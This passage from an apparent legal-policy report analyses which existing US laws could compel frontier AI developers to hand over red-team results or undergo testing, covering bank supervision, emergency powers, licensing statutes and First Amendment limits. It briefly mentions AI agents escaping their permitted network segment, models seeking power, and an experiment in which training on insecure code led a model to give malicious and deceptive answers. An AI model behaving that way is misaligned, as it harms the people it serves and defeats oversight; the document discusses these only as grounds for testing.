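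The examiner then asks for the developer's red-team reports. The bank has only the published summary, unless its contract gives it more. The Consumer Bankers Association and three other industry groups wrote *Third Party Risk Management* (2026) after a meeting that included banks, regulators and Anthropic. It says banks may be unable to get "developmental information, testing results, or performance data" from large vendors, and can't credibly threaten to go elsewhere when only a handful of companies make comparable models. The groups want examiners to stop blaming banks for information they can't get. That position serves banks' interests, but the groups' account of the bargaining is plausible. Developers also have good reason to refuse, since a red-team report can contain working instructions for an attack.

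Banks told the association that they get further with vendors when they can cite a detailed passage in official guidance. They may lose some of that leverage, because four agencies proposed in September to replace their 2023 guidance on suppliers, which the agencies now consider too detailed, though banks would stay liable for what suppliers do in regulated activities (Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026)). Public comments are due by 16 December, and the final version, like the 2023 guidance, will not be binding (Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026)).

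The chain is even weaker if the bank bought its loan tool from a software company that rents the model from the developer, because the bank then has no contract with the developer. The Consumer Bankers Association argues that banks should check how their direct suppliers manage subcontractors but shouldn't have to oversee the subcontractors.

### Going to the developer directly

Bank regulators can examine some suppliers directly, without relying on the bank's contract with them. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank has someone else perform certain services for it, "such performance shall be subject to regulation and examination" as if the bank were doing the work itself (U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*). Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) notes that the agencies already use this power on significant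 suppliers.

The Act covers only services "authorized under this chapter", which include bookkeeping, statistical work and similar functions. Reviewing loan files probably fits, but the developer could argue that it supplies a general tool and that the bank performs the service. If the regulators won that argument, they could ask how reliably the model reviews loan files, how the developer protects the bank's data and what tests it runs before changing the model.

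Bank examiners could not easily demand test results on pathogens, because the Act lets them examine the performance of the service, and a model's knowledge of virology has no bearing on small-business loans. They might be able to demand results on hacking. If a bank gives an AI agent access to its network, both the bank and its examiner have good reason to know whether the agent can break out of the part it is meant to use.

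In practice the agencies have been cautious. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon cloud facility in Virginia, where they could read certain documents on Amazon's laptops but not take anything away. The Consumer Bankers Association lists two obstacles to using the Act, a shortage of examiners and doubts about which vendors it covers, and does not recommend relying on it immediately. It suggests that banks could report vendors that refuse reasonable requests, so that the agencies know whom to examine first. Because there are so few frontier developers, this would not require many examiners, but they would need to understand the models. A survey in Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) found that financial firms were adopting AI at more than twice the rate of their supervisors.

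If a device maker builds on the same model, the FDA's quality rules make the device maker responsible for its suppliers but exempt companies that only make components. The agency would therefore normally pursue the device maker rather than the developer. The FDA does let a supplier send it confidential data directly, in a master file that the device maker can cite without reading, so the developer need not show its reports to a customer. The developer can still decline. The FDA may then refuse the device, but losing one customer is not much of a threat to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

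### Is sector-by-sector coverage enough?

Harker (2026), who used to run the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have tools they can use now. For banks, this is largely right. Many AI harms depend on how a system is used. No general test before release could show whether a loan tool treats bakeries unfairly or a scan reader misses small tumours, and the agencies that know these fields also know which errors matter. They mainly lack will and staff. State attorneys general are less satisfied. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that they want Congress to move in the opposite direction from federal agencies that excluded AI agents from their guidance.

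The argument fails for weapons and cyberattacks, because the person who misuses a model may not be a regulated firm. Someone who asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen deals directly with the developer, without a bank or device maker in between that a regulator could question. No sector regulator is responsible for reviewing the model before its release. The FTC's powers cut across industries but are poorly suited to these harms, and the laws that license work with dangerous materials were written for laboratories and reactors.

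The response to Anthropic's Mythos model showed the limits of overseeing AI through bank regulation. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned bank chiefs to Washington to make sure they were defending their banks against the model (Bloomberg Government, *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*, 2026). The next month, regulators paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks to give them time to strengthen their systems (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*, 2026). Both steps were sensible, but they dealt only with the banks' defences. Bank supervision gave officials no obvious way to make Anthropic run another test or hold the model back, and Anthropic had already limited access voluntarily.

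Noonan and colleagues add that banks and regulators were testing the new technology. If a bank gets early access to a model and tests it on its own systems, the results become part of the bank's records, and an examiner can ask for them. Bank supervisors could therefore learn something about a model's hacking ability before the public can use it, but only from the tests the bank chose to run on a model the developer chose to share.

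## Do emergency powers or existing licensing laws reach AI models?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) might let a president require tests (level 3) before a developer sells access to its model abroad, but it gives the president little power over sales to American customers. The other laws people often suggest cover radio stations, nuclear secrets, dangerous pathogens and foreign investment. Of these, only investment review is a practical way to require testing, and it applies only to developers seeking foreign funding.

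Ball and Frazier thought that reviewing American models under IEEPA or the Communications Act would require "stretched interpretations" that judges would probably reject. They seem to be right about the Communications Act but to dismiss IEEPA a little too quickly.

### The best case for IEEPA

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) lets a U.S. president act only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and only after declaring a national emergency over that threat. Officials would therefore base the emergency declaration on foreign hackers who use an American model, because an American who uses the same model to make a pathogen is not a foreign threat.

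The president can then investigate, regulate, compel or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest", and can do so through licences. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the government could use this power to make American developers undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. The president would ban those sales and license developers whose models had been through the tests.

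IEEPA also avoids the main weakness of the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which was that the order depended on calling remote use an "export". IEEPA covers transactions, and a paid subscription is plainly one. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review essay on that order.

The Act also lets the president require sworn reports about a covered transaction "before, during, or after" it takes place, and demand the related records. If the imagined developer wanted to sell its new model to a Canadian bank, officials could ask for the red-team reports and written answers about them (levels 1 and 2). Breaking an order can bring a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the penalty on a $30 million contract would be $60 million.

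### After the tariff decision

*Learning Resources* weakens this plan less than it might seem, because IEEPA lists prohibiting transactions as a power and licensing as a method, but does not list raising revenue. Before the tariffs in that case, presidents had used IEEPA for decades to block transactions, but never to impose a tariff.

The decision is a much greater obstacle for a president who wants to control a model's release within the United States. The U.S. Supreme Court described the listed actions as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A U.S. developer selling to a customer in Ohio is neither a foreign actor nor engaged in foreign commerce.

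Government lawyers could answer that a foreigner has an interest in the model if a foreign fund owns shares in the developer, and the words "any interest" give this argument some support. But many large American companies have foreign shareholders, so this reading would let a president direct their domestic business by declaring an emergency. Judges who rejected the tariffs would probably reject this reading too, whether or not they relied on the major questions doctrine. The Court did not say how far the power to regulate imports extends, so the outer limits of the Act remain unsettled.

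### Are a model's answers "informational materials"?

IEEPA does not let the president regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. The Act's examples include publications, films, photographs, compact disks and news feeds. Export rules have no equally broad exclusion, and partly for that reason the Harvard essay describes IEEPA as an even weaker basis than those rules for restricting a model.

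The closest cases concern TikTok. In August 2020, President Trump used IEEPA to order a ban on transactions with TikTok's Chinese owner. The government argued that it was restricting business deals and that any effect on users' videos was incidental. Two federal trial judges disagreed, as Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) recount in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. The judges considered the videos informational materials and pointed out that a ban on the app's business partners would indirectly stop people from exchanging them. Both blocked the restrictions. President Biden revoked the orders in 2021, before an appeals court ruled.

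A developer would argue that a model's essays and pictures resemble the Act's examples, and that a ban on foreign subscriptions stops their export. Legion LegalTech made this argument about Fable in its lawsuit over the June order.

The government has a good reply in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), a criminal case about chemical-engineering software marketed to Iranian companies. According to Casey and colleagues, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld a Treasury rule that denies the exclusion for informational materials to anything "not fully created and in existence" at the date of the transaction. A model generates its answer after the customer has paid and asked a question. This reply would not work for a sale of weights, because they already exist when the developer sells them. The government could still argue that a file nobody can read is not informational.

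The exclusion also does not cover items that export law already controls on certain grounds, and an Arizona court applied that limit to software in 2008. The Commerce Department could therefore try to overcome the objection by putting model weights back on its control list. But it could then attach the testing condition to an ordinary export licence and would have little need for IEEPA.

### The proposed rule for cloud providers

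The government's main attempt to use IEEPA on AI training concerned foreigners renting American computers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department (2024) proposed that cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. It relied on IEEPA and two executive orders, under an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015.

Providers would also have had to report any transaction with a foreigner that could result in a large AI model capable of aiding malicious cyber activity, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. Commerce could have restricted or set conditions on accounts that it had reasonable grounds to believe foreigners were using for attacks.

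The proposed rule fits the Act well because both the customer and the threat are foreign. Officials would have learned that someone abroad was training a model, but not what the finished model could do. The rule would not have applied to an American developer training its own model. Commerce had not finalized it by March 2025, according to the policy database AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. When the government acted on rented chips in November 2026, it used export controls.

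IEEPA would also work for requiring foreign developers to have their models tested. Bullock and colleagues suggest requiring these developers to take safety measures before selling a model in the United States. A president could ban Americans from paying for a Chinese chatbot until its developer had let CAISI test it. The ban would do little about a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download for free. IEEPA's exclusion for informational materials also covers imports.

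### Closing a data centre under the Communications Act

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president who has proclaimed a war, disaster or other national emergency close certain radio stations and devices, or put them under government control. The section, codified in the U.S. Code as *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*, covers any device that can emit radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

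The best argument for applying section 606(c) to AI is that computers, such as those with 3-gigahertz processors, emit radiation in the range it covers. But a rack of servers is not useful as a navigational aid, and Congress clarified this power in 1951 because it was worried about radio equipment that could guide an enemy. Bullock and colleagues say no president has ever used section 606(c). No president has used it on computers, but President Roosevelt issued an order on the use and control of radio stations under section 606 three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

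Subsection 606(d) fits a data centre somewhat better because it covers facilities for "wire communication", and customers reach a model over cables. The president could close such a facility or let a government department use it, but only during a war or threat of war involving the United States, or in the six months afterwards.

Neither subsection lets officials demand reports or tests. If a court accepted that a data centre was a wire facility, closing it would halt the model (level 6) and everything else running there. Taking control of the data centre might also give officials physical possession of the weights (level 5), though the government would owe compensation. Using a power this drastic to get a test result would be very hard to defend.

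### Nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". It can apply even to information that did not come from a government file. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had written largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

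A model could likewise work out a secret by combining public facts. Bullock and colleagues describe how the Energy Department might base a licensing system on this risk. It would issue a rule declaring that models that fail certain safety criteria are likely to produce restricted data and so need a permit under the existing system for access to such data. The attorney general can also ask a court to block conduct that the department believes is about to violate the Act.

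The ban on communicating restricted data applies to someone who has "reason to believe" that the data will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign country. A developer that releases a general assistant can argue that it had no such reason. The model's weights also aren't obviously weapons data just because a skilled user might extract some from them. The permit system was designed for people who want access to secrets, and extending it to a whole model would raise free-speech objections.

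A developer does not seem to need a permit to ask its own model how a warhead works. But staff without security clearances may be unable to tell whether the answer is correct, and if it is, they may be holding information they can't freely share with an outside tester. Cleared government experts are better placed to run this test. The Act gives the developer a good reason to invite them, but it does not clearly give them the right to test the model uninvited.

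### Dangerous pathogens

After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress set up what is now the Federal Select Agent Program. Under it, the health and agriculture departments regulate who may possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins.

An AI model can explain how to grow a listed virus without possessing it, so the best argument for covering models comes from 42 U.S.C. 262a(b), which requires the health department to set security measures that "prevent access" to listed agents for terrorism or other crimes. Some scholars think this wording would let the department make DNA-synthesis companies check their orders for dangerous sequences. An official could argue that testing models also helps keep pathogens away from terrorists.

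Extending this provision from DNA to a chatbot's advice goes too far, because a synthesis company may ship the physical material for a pathogen, while a chatbot supplies text. The subsection's title refers to transfers of listed agents, and Bullock and colleagues report that the department's regulations under it have covered only that subject. They expect courts would reject a licensing system for models based on this provision alone.

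The programme has more effect on how a developer tests. Staff can question a model about anthrax without registering. If a trial required volunteers to grow a listed pathogen, the laboratory would need to register. Using a harmless substitute would avoid registration but make the trial somewhat less realistic.

The government could also use the criminal bans on biological and chemical weapons, which let it sue to stop prohibited conduct. Prosecutors would have to show that releasing a general model amounts to "knowingly" assisting a weapons maker, and Bullock and colleagues found no precedent for such a suit. A red-team report showing that the model gives real help would be the government's best evidence of knowledge, so a developer's lawyers might prefer not to run the test.

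### Conditions on foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments for national-security risks and can recommend that the president block them. A 2018 law expanded its authority beyond takeovers to include some minority stakes in companies that develop critical technology.

Suppose a foreign state fund wants to buy 8% of the imagined developer and take a seat on its board, and the committee fears that the fund could get hold of the weights. The committee can approve the deal if the developer agrees to keep the fund's staff away from the weights, report any breach, and pay an outside auditor to check every year. Such agreements can also give the government power over a company's decisions. To complete its purchase of U.S. Steel in 2025, Nippon Steel accepted a "golden share" that lets the government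 veto some of U.S. Steel's decisions.

The committee could probably ask for capability tests as well (level 3), since the harm from a leak depends on what the model can do. But the conditions must address a risk that arises from the investment. A promise to test whether the fund could extract the weights easily meets this requirement. The committee could not justify a promise to delay every American release until officials are satisfied in the same way, although a developer that badly needs the money might agree to it.

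The committee can use this power only when a developer takes foreign investment. A developer can avoid it by raising money from Americans, or by turning the investor away if it dislikes the committee's terms.

### How long could a testing condition last in a crisis?

If a foreign intelligence service used an American model to shut down several hospitals, and the president wanted every comparable model tested within a week, IEEPA is the only power discussed here that he could plausibly use against developers in general. He could suspend their foreign sales and grant licenses to developers that let CAISI test their models (level 4). A developer with many foreign customers might agree to testing, but one that sold mainly to Americans could refuse and keep selling in the United States.

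In theory, such an order could last for years. Casey and colleagues found that IEEPA emergencies often last nearly a decade, and the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2024. The president renews them annually. Congress can end one only by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

Courts are a more serious threat to the order. They can review agency decisions under IEEPA for arbitrariness, unlike decisions under the export-control statute, though officials may show a judge classified evidence in private. A judge blocked the first TikTok restriction less than two months after Trump's order. The tariffs lasted about a year because the lower courts put their own rulings on hold until the Supreme Court decided (Congressional Research Service, 2026). With hospitals offline, a judge would probably hesitate to suspend a testing order immediately,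 and CAISI could test the leading models in a few weeks.

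## Does the First Amendment protect developers from compelled testing and disclosure?

The First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, gives a developer little protection against a confidential demand for test scores. It gives more protection against a demand for the developer's opinion of how dangerous its model is, especially if the public will read the answer. An order not to release a model could be the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, but only if courts treat releasing a model as speech, which is unsettled.

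Free-speech claims can help a developer six weeks from release because they make it easier to get a preliminary injunction, which suspends a demand while a lawsuit continues. To get one, a company must show that it would otherwise suffer harm that no later ruling could repair, and courts presume such harm when a company loses speech rights, even briefly. Constitutional objections are also among the few objections to export controls that courts still hear.

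### Is a model speech?

A developer can raise a First Amendment objection to writing a report without proving that its model is speech, because the report itself is plainly speech. Whether the model is speech matters more when officials want to use the model, copy its weights or delay its release (levels 4 to 6).

The leading cases come from the 1990s, when exporting encryption software required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and discuss it with other cryptographers. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that his source code was expression because cryptographers use code to exchange ideas, but it did not extend that protection to object code, the form that computers run. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion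 so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. The opinion is still influential, but courts don't have to follow it because it was withdrawn.

A developer may lose a First Amendment case even if the court agrees that code is speech. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for controlling it. A year later, the federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. It accepted that the program was partly speech, but concluded that the order targeted what the program did.

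Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not the weights. They reason that people don't discuss trillions of numbers individually, and that the weights give instructions to a machine, much like object code. This argument is persuasive for weights that a company keeps on its own servers, but less so for weights that researchers publish for others to study and retrain, because publishing them resembles the exchange of ideas in *Junger*.

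xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has argued that an AI model is itself a form of expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026). The best support for this is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. A developer also makes choices, in training, about what its model will say and refuse. But Justice Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether a platform is still expressing itself if it asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which ones those are. A developer that trained its model on detailed written rules would have a better answer than one that can't explain the model's behaviour.

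Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's answers when a person uses the model as a tool for speaking, and note that people also have a right to receive speech. They doubt that the model has rights of its own. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The federal trial judge in Florida was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the point.

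AI outputs that take effect without anyone reading them have the weakest claim to First Amendment protection. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the federal appeals court in New York held that a program's signals to buy and sell currency futures were not protected speech when customers followed them mechanically. An AI agent that sends commands directly into someone's network is similar. A chatbot's explanation of how a virus spreads is much closer to a textbook, so officials would find it easier to defend limits based on hacking than limits based on virology.

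### When can the government make a company speak?

In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI explain the three tests that courts apply to compelled statements. Two of the tests cover only commercial speech, which mainly means advertising and other statements about a possible sale.

| Test | What it covers | What the government must show |
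|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual, uncontroversial commercial statements | The demand is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other rules about the content of speech | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

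Most disclosure laws pass the first test, and few laws pass the last. The choice of test therefore often decides the case.

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require a lawyer to disclose in his advertisements that clients who lost might still owe court costs. He had advertised that they would owe no legal fees. The Court reasoned that an advertiser has little legitimate interest in leaving out such a fact.

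The Court limited this rule in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates (NIFLA) v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the lenient test because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. But it did not question the legality of long-accepted health and safety warnings, or of requirements to disclose uncontroversial facts about commercial products.

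Judges have since disagreed about what makes a fact controversial. The Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones in 2019 but later rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Developers could make the same argument, since experts also disagree about how much a model's help with biology adds to the risk of an attack. Some judges and companies would go further and apply *Zauderer* only to disclosures that correct misleading advertisements. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe this as a minority view.

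### Two California laws that asked for opinions

In August and September 2024, the same three Ninth Circuit judges ruled against parts of two California disclosure laws. Judge Milan Smith wrote both opinions.

*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a law on websites and apps that children are likely to use. Before offering a new feature, a company had to assess eight kinds of risk to children, including the risk that they would see "harmful, or potentially harmful" content. It then had to plan how to reduce those risks before any child used the feature. The attorney general could ask for the assessment but had to keep it confidential.

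California argued that the assessment duty was a rule about managing data. Smith answered with the state's own example of a student who researches eating disorders for school and is then shown more material about them. The company can't say whether this is a risk without deciding which material about eating disorders is harmful. The judges thought the law made companies give opinions about other people's speech and act as censors for the state. They applied strict scrutiny and kept the duty blocked.

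The judges objected to making companies measure the risk that children would see "disfavored speech online", a phrase the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) quotes from the opinion. They thought that requiring companies to measure and report certain other risks might be acceptable.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned reports that large social media companies had to send the attorney general twice a year. Each company had to say whether and how its terms of service defined six categories of content, including hate speech, extremism and disinformation. It also had to count the posts it had flagged and removed in each category. A company that left out required information risked a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

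California called this a transparency measure, and Smith replied, "transparency into what?" He accepted that a company's existing terms of service may be commercial speech, but said its opinions about them and its reasons for them are not. A company without a definition could say so, but that didn't change his conclusion. The judges again applied strict scrutiny, and California didn't argue that the law could pass it. Smith suggested that a state might instead require companies to disclose whether they moderate a category, without defining it, or to provide a sample of removed posts, but he did not say that such rules would be lawful. California settled the case in 2025 and agreed not to enforce these provisions.

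The judges blocked the requirement to report statistics along with the requirement to provide definitions, because companies had to sort their figures into the disputed categories. A requirement to report numbers can therefore still be blocked under the First Amendment. Making developers count a chatbot's "extremist" answers would raise the same problem, but having them report the number of successful break-ins to a test network would not.

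The Ninth Circuit has since become less receptive to challenges to whole laws. In September 2025 it largely rejected NetChoice's challenge to another California law, according to Johnson's *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (2026). In March 2026 it lifted much of a second injunction against the children's law. It left the limits on using children's data and on manipulative design blocked because the judges thought they were probably too vague, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). The duty to assess risks before launch also remains blocked, K-12 Dive reports. This trend helps a state defending a broad statute more than an official writing to one developer, because that developer can challenge the letter on its own facts.

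### xAI's two lawsuits

The first major court test of an AI disclosure law concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law compels it to speak, takes its trade secrets and is too vague.

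Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction in March 2026. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models, and he rejected xAI's argument that the law was really aimed at bias in training data. He also wrote that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

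California's victory was narrow. Bernal thought the summaries might be factual and uncontroversial, but he used the *Central Hudson* test because the case had so little to do with misleading advertisements. Under that test, xAI can still argue that California asked for more than it needed. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that Bernal also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and asks for strict scrutiny. California wants the lenient test. So does the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from a free-speech group at Columbia University, which argues that accurate information about commercial products helps the public. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency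 laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. A ruling based only on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten them much less.

In April 2026 xAI also sued over a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as jobs and loans. The law requires developers to make disclosures and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI argues that Colorado is forcing developers to promote the state's views on contested subjects such as racial justice (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *xAI v. Weiser*). The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Enforcement stopped temporarily while legislators considered changing the law (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado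 AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*). No court appears to have ruled on xAI's claims.

A developer could use the federal government's own Colorado arguments against a federal demand to change how a model discusses politics. Those arguments would help little against a demand for hacking scores, because reporting those scores doesn't require the developer to adopt anyone's views.

### Reports that only officials read

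Reporting test results to the government confidentially avoids most of the harm that publishing them could do, but a reporting requirement can still raise First Amendment problems. In *NetChoice*, Smith rejected the state's argument that confidentiality resolved the First Amendment question. He cited *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the attorney general the names of their major donors. The state had promised to keep the names secret, but it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the charities' confidential filings online.

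That case was about freedom of association. Donors to an unpopular cause may fear threats if their names leak, and California had hardly used the donor lists in its investigations. A model's score on a virology test doesn't expose anyone to such threats, and officials could clearly use it to prepare defences against an attack.

Other appeals courts have given more weight to the fact that only the government receives the information. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), a lawyer refused to name clients on a tax form that reports large cash payments. The federal appeals court in St. Louis rejected his free-speech claim, partly because he was required to inform the government, not to spread a message he disagreed with. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to giving regulators details of its holdings. The D.C. Circuit also ruled for the government and noted that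 the agency was the only audience.

These decisions fit ordinary practice better than a rule that every compelled filing must pass strict scrutiny. Companies report income to the tax authorities and crashes to the road-safety regulator, and few people would argue that the government needs a compelling justification for each form. Requiring a developer to hand over existing documents, such as an old red-team report, is easier to justify because the developer doesn't have to write anything new.

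The government does lose the commercial-speech argument when reports are confidential. Bernal treated the training-data summaries as commercial speech because customers could use them to choose a model. Customers never see a confidential report, so officials would have to defend the requirement under cases like *Sindel* instead of *Zauderer*. The secrecy rules in the Defense Production Act and the FTC Act would strengthen that defense. If Congress passes the House bill that sends all challenges under the Defense Production Act to the D.C. Circuit, *Full Value* will become especially useful to the government as precedent.

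### Approval before release

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts distrust prior restraints more than almost any other limit on speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In a rare exception, a judge found the danger great enough to block an article about the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive*.

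A licensing system is a milder form of prior restraint, because it lets some speech through. The Supreme Court set out the rules for such systems in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Court overturned his conviction because a film-maker whose work the censors rejected had no assurance of a quick decision by a judge. Under *Freedman* and later cases, officials who license speech need:

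- clear standards for approving or refusing it;
- a short, fixed deadline, after which they must grant the licence or go to court;
- a prompt ruling from a judge;
- evidence, because they carry the burden of proving that the speech is unprotected.

Even a short legal deadline can run past a developer's planned release date. In a 1971 case about customs officers seizing obscene photographs, the Supreme Court allowed 14 days to start court proceedings and another 60 to finish them. That total of 74 days is longer than the 42 days in which the hypothetical developer plans to release its model.

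The June 2026 order against Anthropic would have failed almost all of these requirements. Lutnick gave no standard or deadline, and left it to Anthropic to satisfy officials. Export licences have similar weaknesses, since the applicant has to persuade the agencies and can seldom go to court. The *Bernstein* panel objected to the encryption rules for much the same reasons. If judges treated a model as speech, the limits on court review that usually protect export controls would make them more vulnerable to challenge.

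Mark and Scher argue that a carefully written licensing law could survive anyway. They say safety tests check for dangerous conduct, such as breaking into networks or seeking power, rather than a model's opinions. A court that agreed would consider the law content-neutral. The government would then need only an important interest, and courts have accepted interests as modest as highway safety and saving energy. The *Freedman* safeguards would not apply either, because the Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that a content-neutral permit system doesn't need them if it has adequate standards.

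This works better for some tests than for others. Examiners can judge a hacking test by whether the model got into the network, but they have to read a model's output about pathogens to decide whether it is dangerous. Mark and Scher accept that a court might call the pathogen test content-based. They also raise the objection that safety training can change a model's output on unrelated subjects. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it gave malicious and deceptive answers in other conversations.

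If strict scrutiny applied, the government would rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court let Congress ban people from training designated terrorist groups, even in international law and peaceful negotiation, without proof that an attack was imminent, which shows that the government can act against a future danger. But the ban covered only work done for those groups or under their direction, and people could still speak independently in support of them. A developer that releases a model to the public isn't working with terrorists, so officials would need strong test results on that particular model to overcome this difference.

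### Four demands on the imagined developer

The demand safest from a First Amendment challenge is for raw scores from biological-misuse tests that the developer has already run, sent to officials in confidence. If 21 of 30 novices completed a laboratory task with the model's help, against 12 of 30 without it, those numbers would be facts about the developer's own product. The demand would be harder to defend if the developer had to publish the numbers on its website next to a government label such as "dangerous", because the developer could compare the label to the glyphosate warning.

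An order to run a new test would also probably survive a First Amendment challenge. Running an experiment is conduct, and nobody outside the laboratory would mistake the model's answers for the company's message. The developer could object more strongly if officials ordered a test for political bias or required it to retrain the model to avoid a subject. Its best defence against a test of pathogen or hacking capabilities remains that most statutes don't authorize officials to order one.

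A demand for a narrative of "catastrophic risk" is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, particularly if the developer has to publish it. The future of AI is a political subject, and a developer may sincerely believe that fears of catastrophe are exaggerated. It could argue under *NetChoice* and *X Corp.* that the government is requiring it to give an opinion in the government's terms. It could also argue that deciding which answers about virology are too dangerous means judging speech. The government would reply that it is asking about mass deaths, not offensive or upsetting content, which is a substantial difference.

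Officials can avoid much of this dispute by asking for facts instead of judgments, as Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to do. They could ask which tests the developer ran, what result would have led it to delay the release, and what it changed. Defining risks precisely also helps. California's frontier-safety law defines a catastrophic risk partly by its scale: it must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers can estimate that risk without agreeing that it is high. The law also mostly requires them to explain policies they have written themselves, which is closer to publishing existing terms of service than to adopting the state's opinions.

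If releasing a model is speech, a hold on release is the most vulnerable of the four to a First Amendment challenge, because it would block the speech before anyone heard it. A developer that planned to publish its weights for other researchers would have the strongest claim, and one selling an agent that acts on computer networks would have the weakest. The government could strengthen its case by publishing the standard, limiting the hold to a couple of weeks, and going to court itself if it wanted longer. If a judge decided that the release wasn't speech, the First Amendment wouldn't require any of these safeguards, and the developer would have to argue that no statute allowed the hold.

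## What can the United Kingdom and the European Union demand under laws not written for frontier models?

British and European regulators can require a company to write a new risk assessment (level 2) before it launches an AI product that uses personal data or belongs to an online platform. They can sometimes also order a halt (level 6). But these laws protect personal data and platform users, so the assessments rarely need to cover pathogens or cyberattacks.

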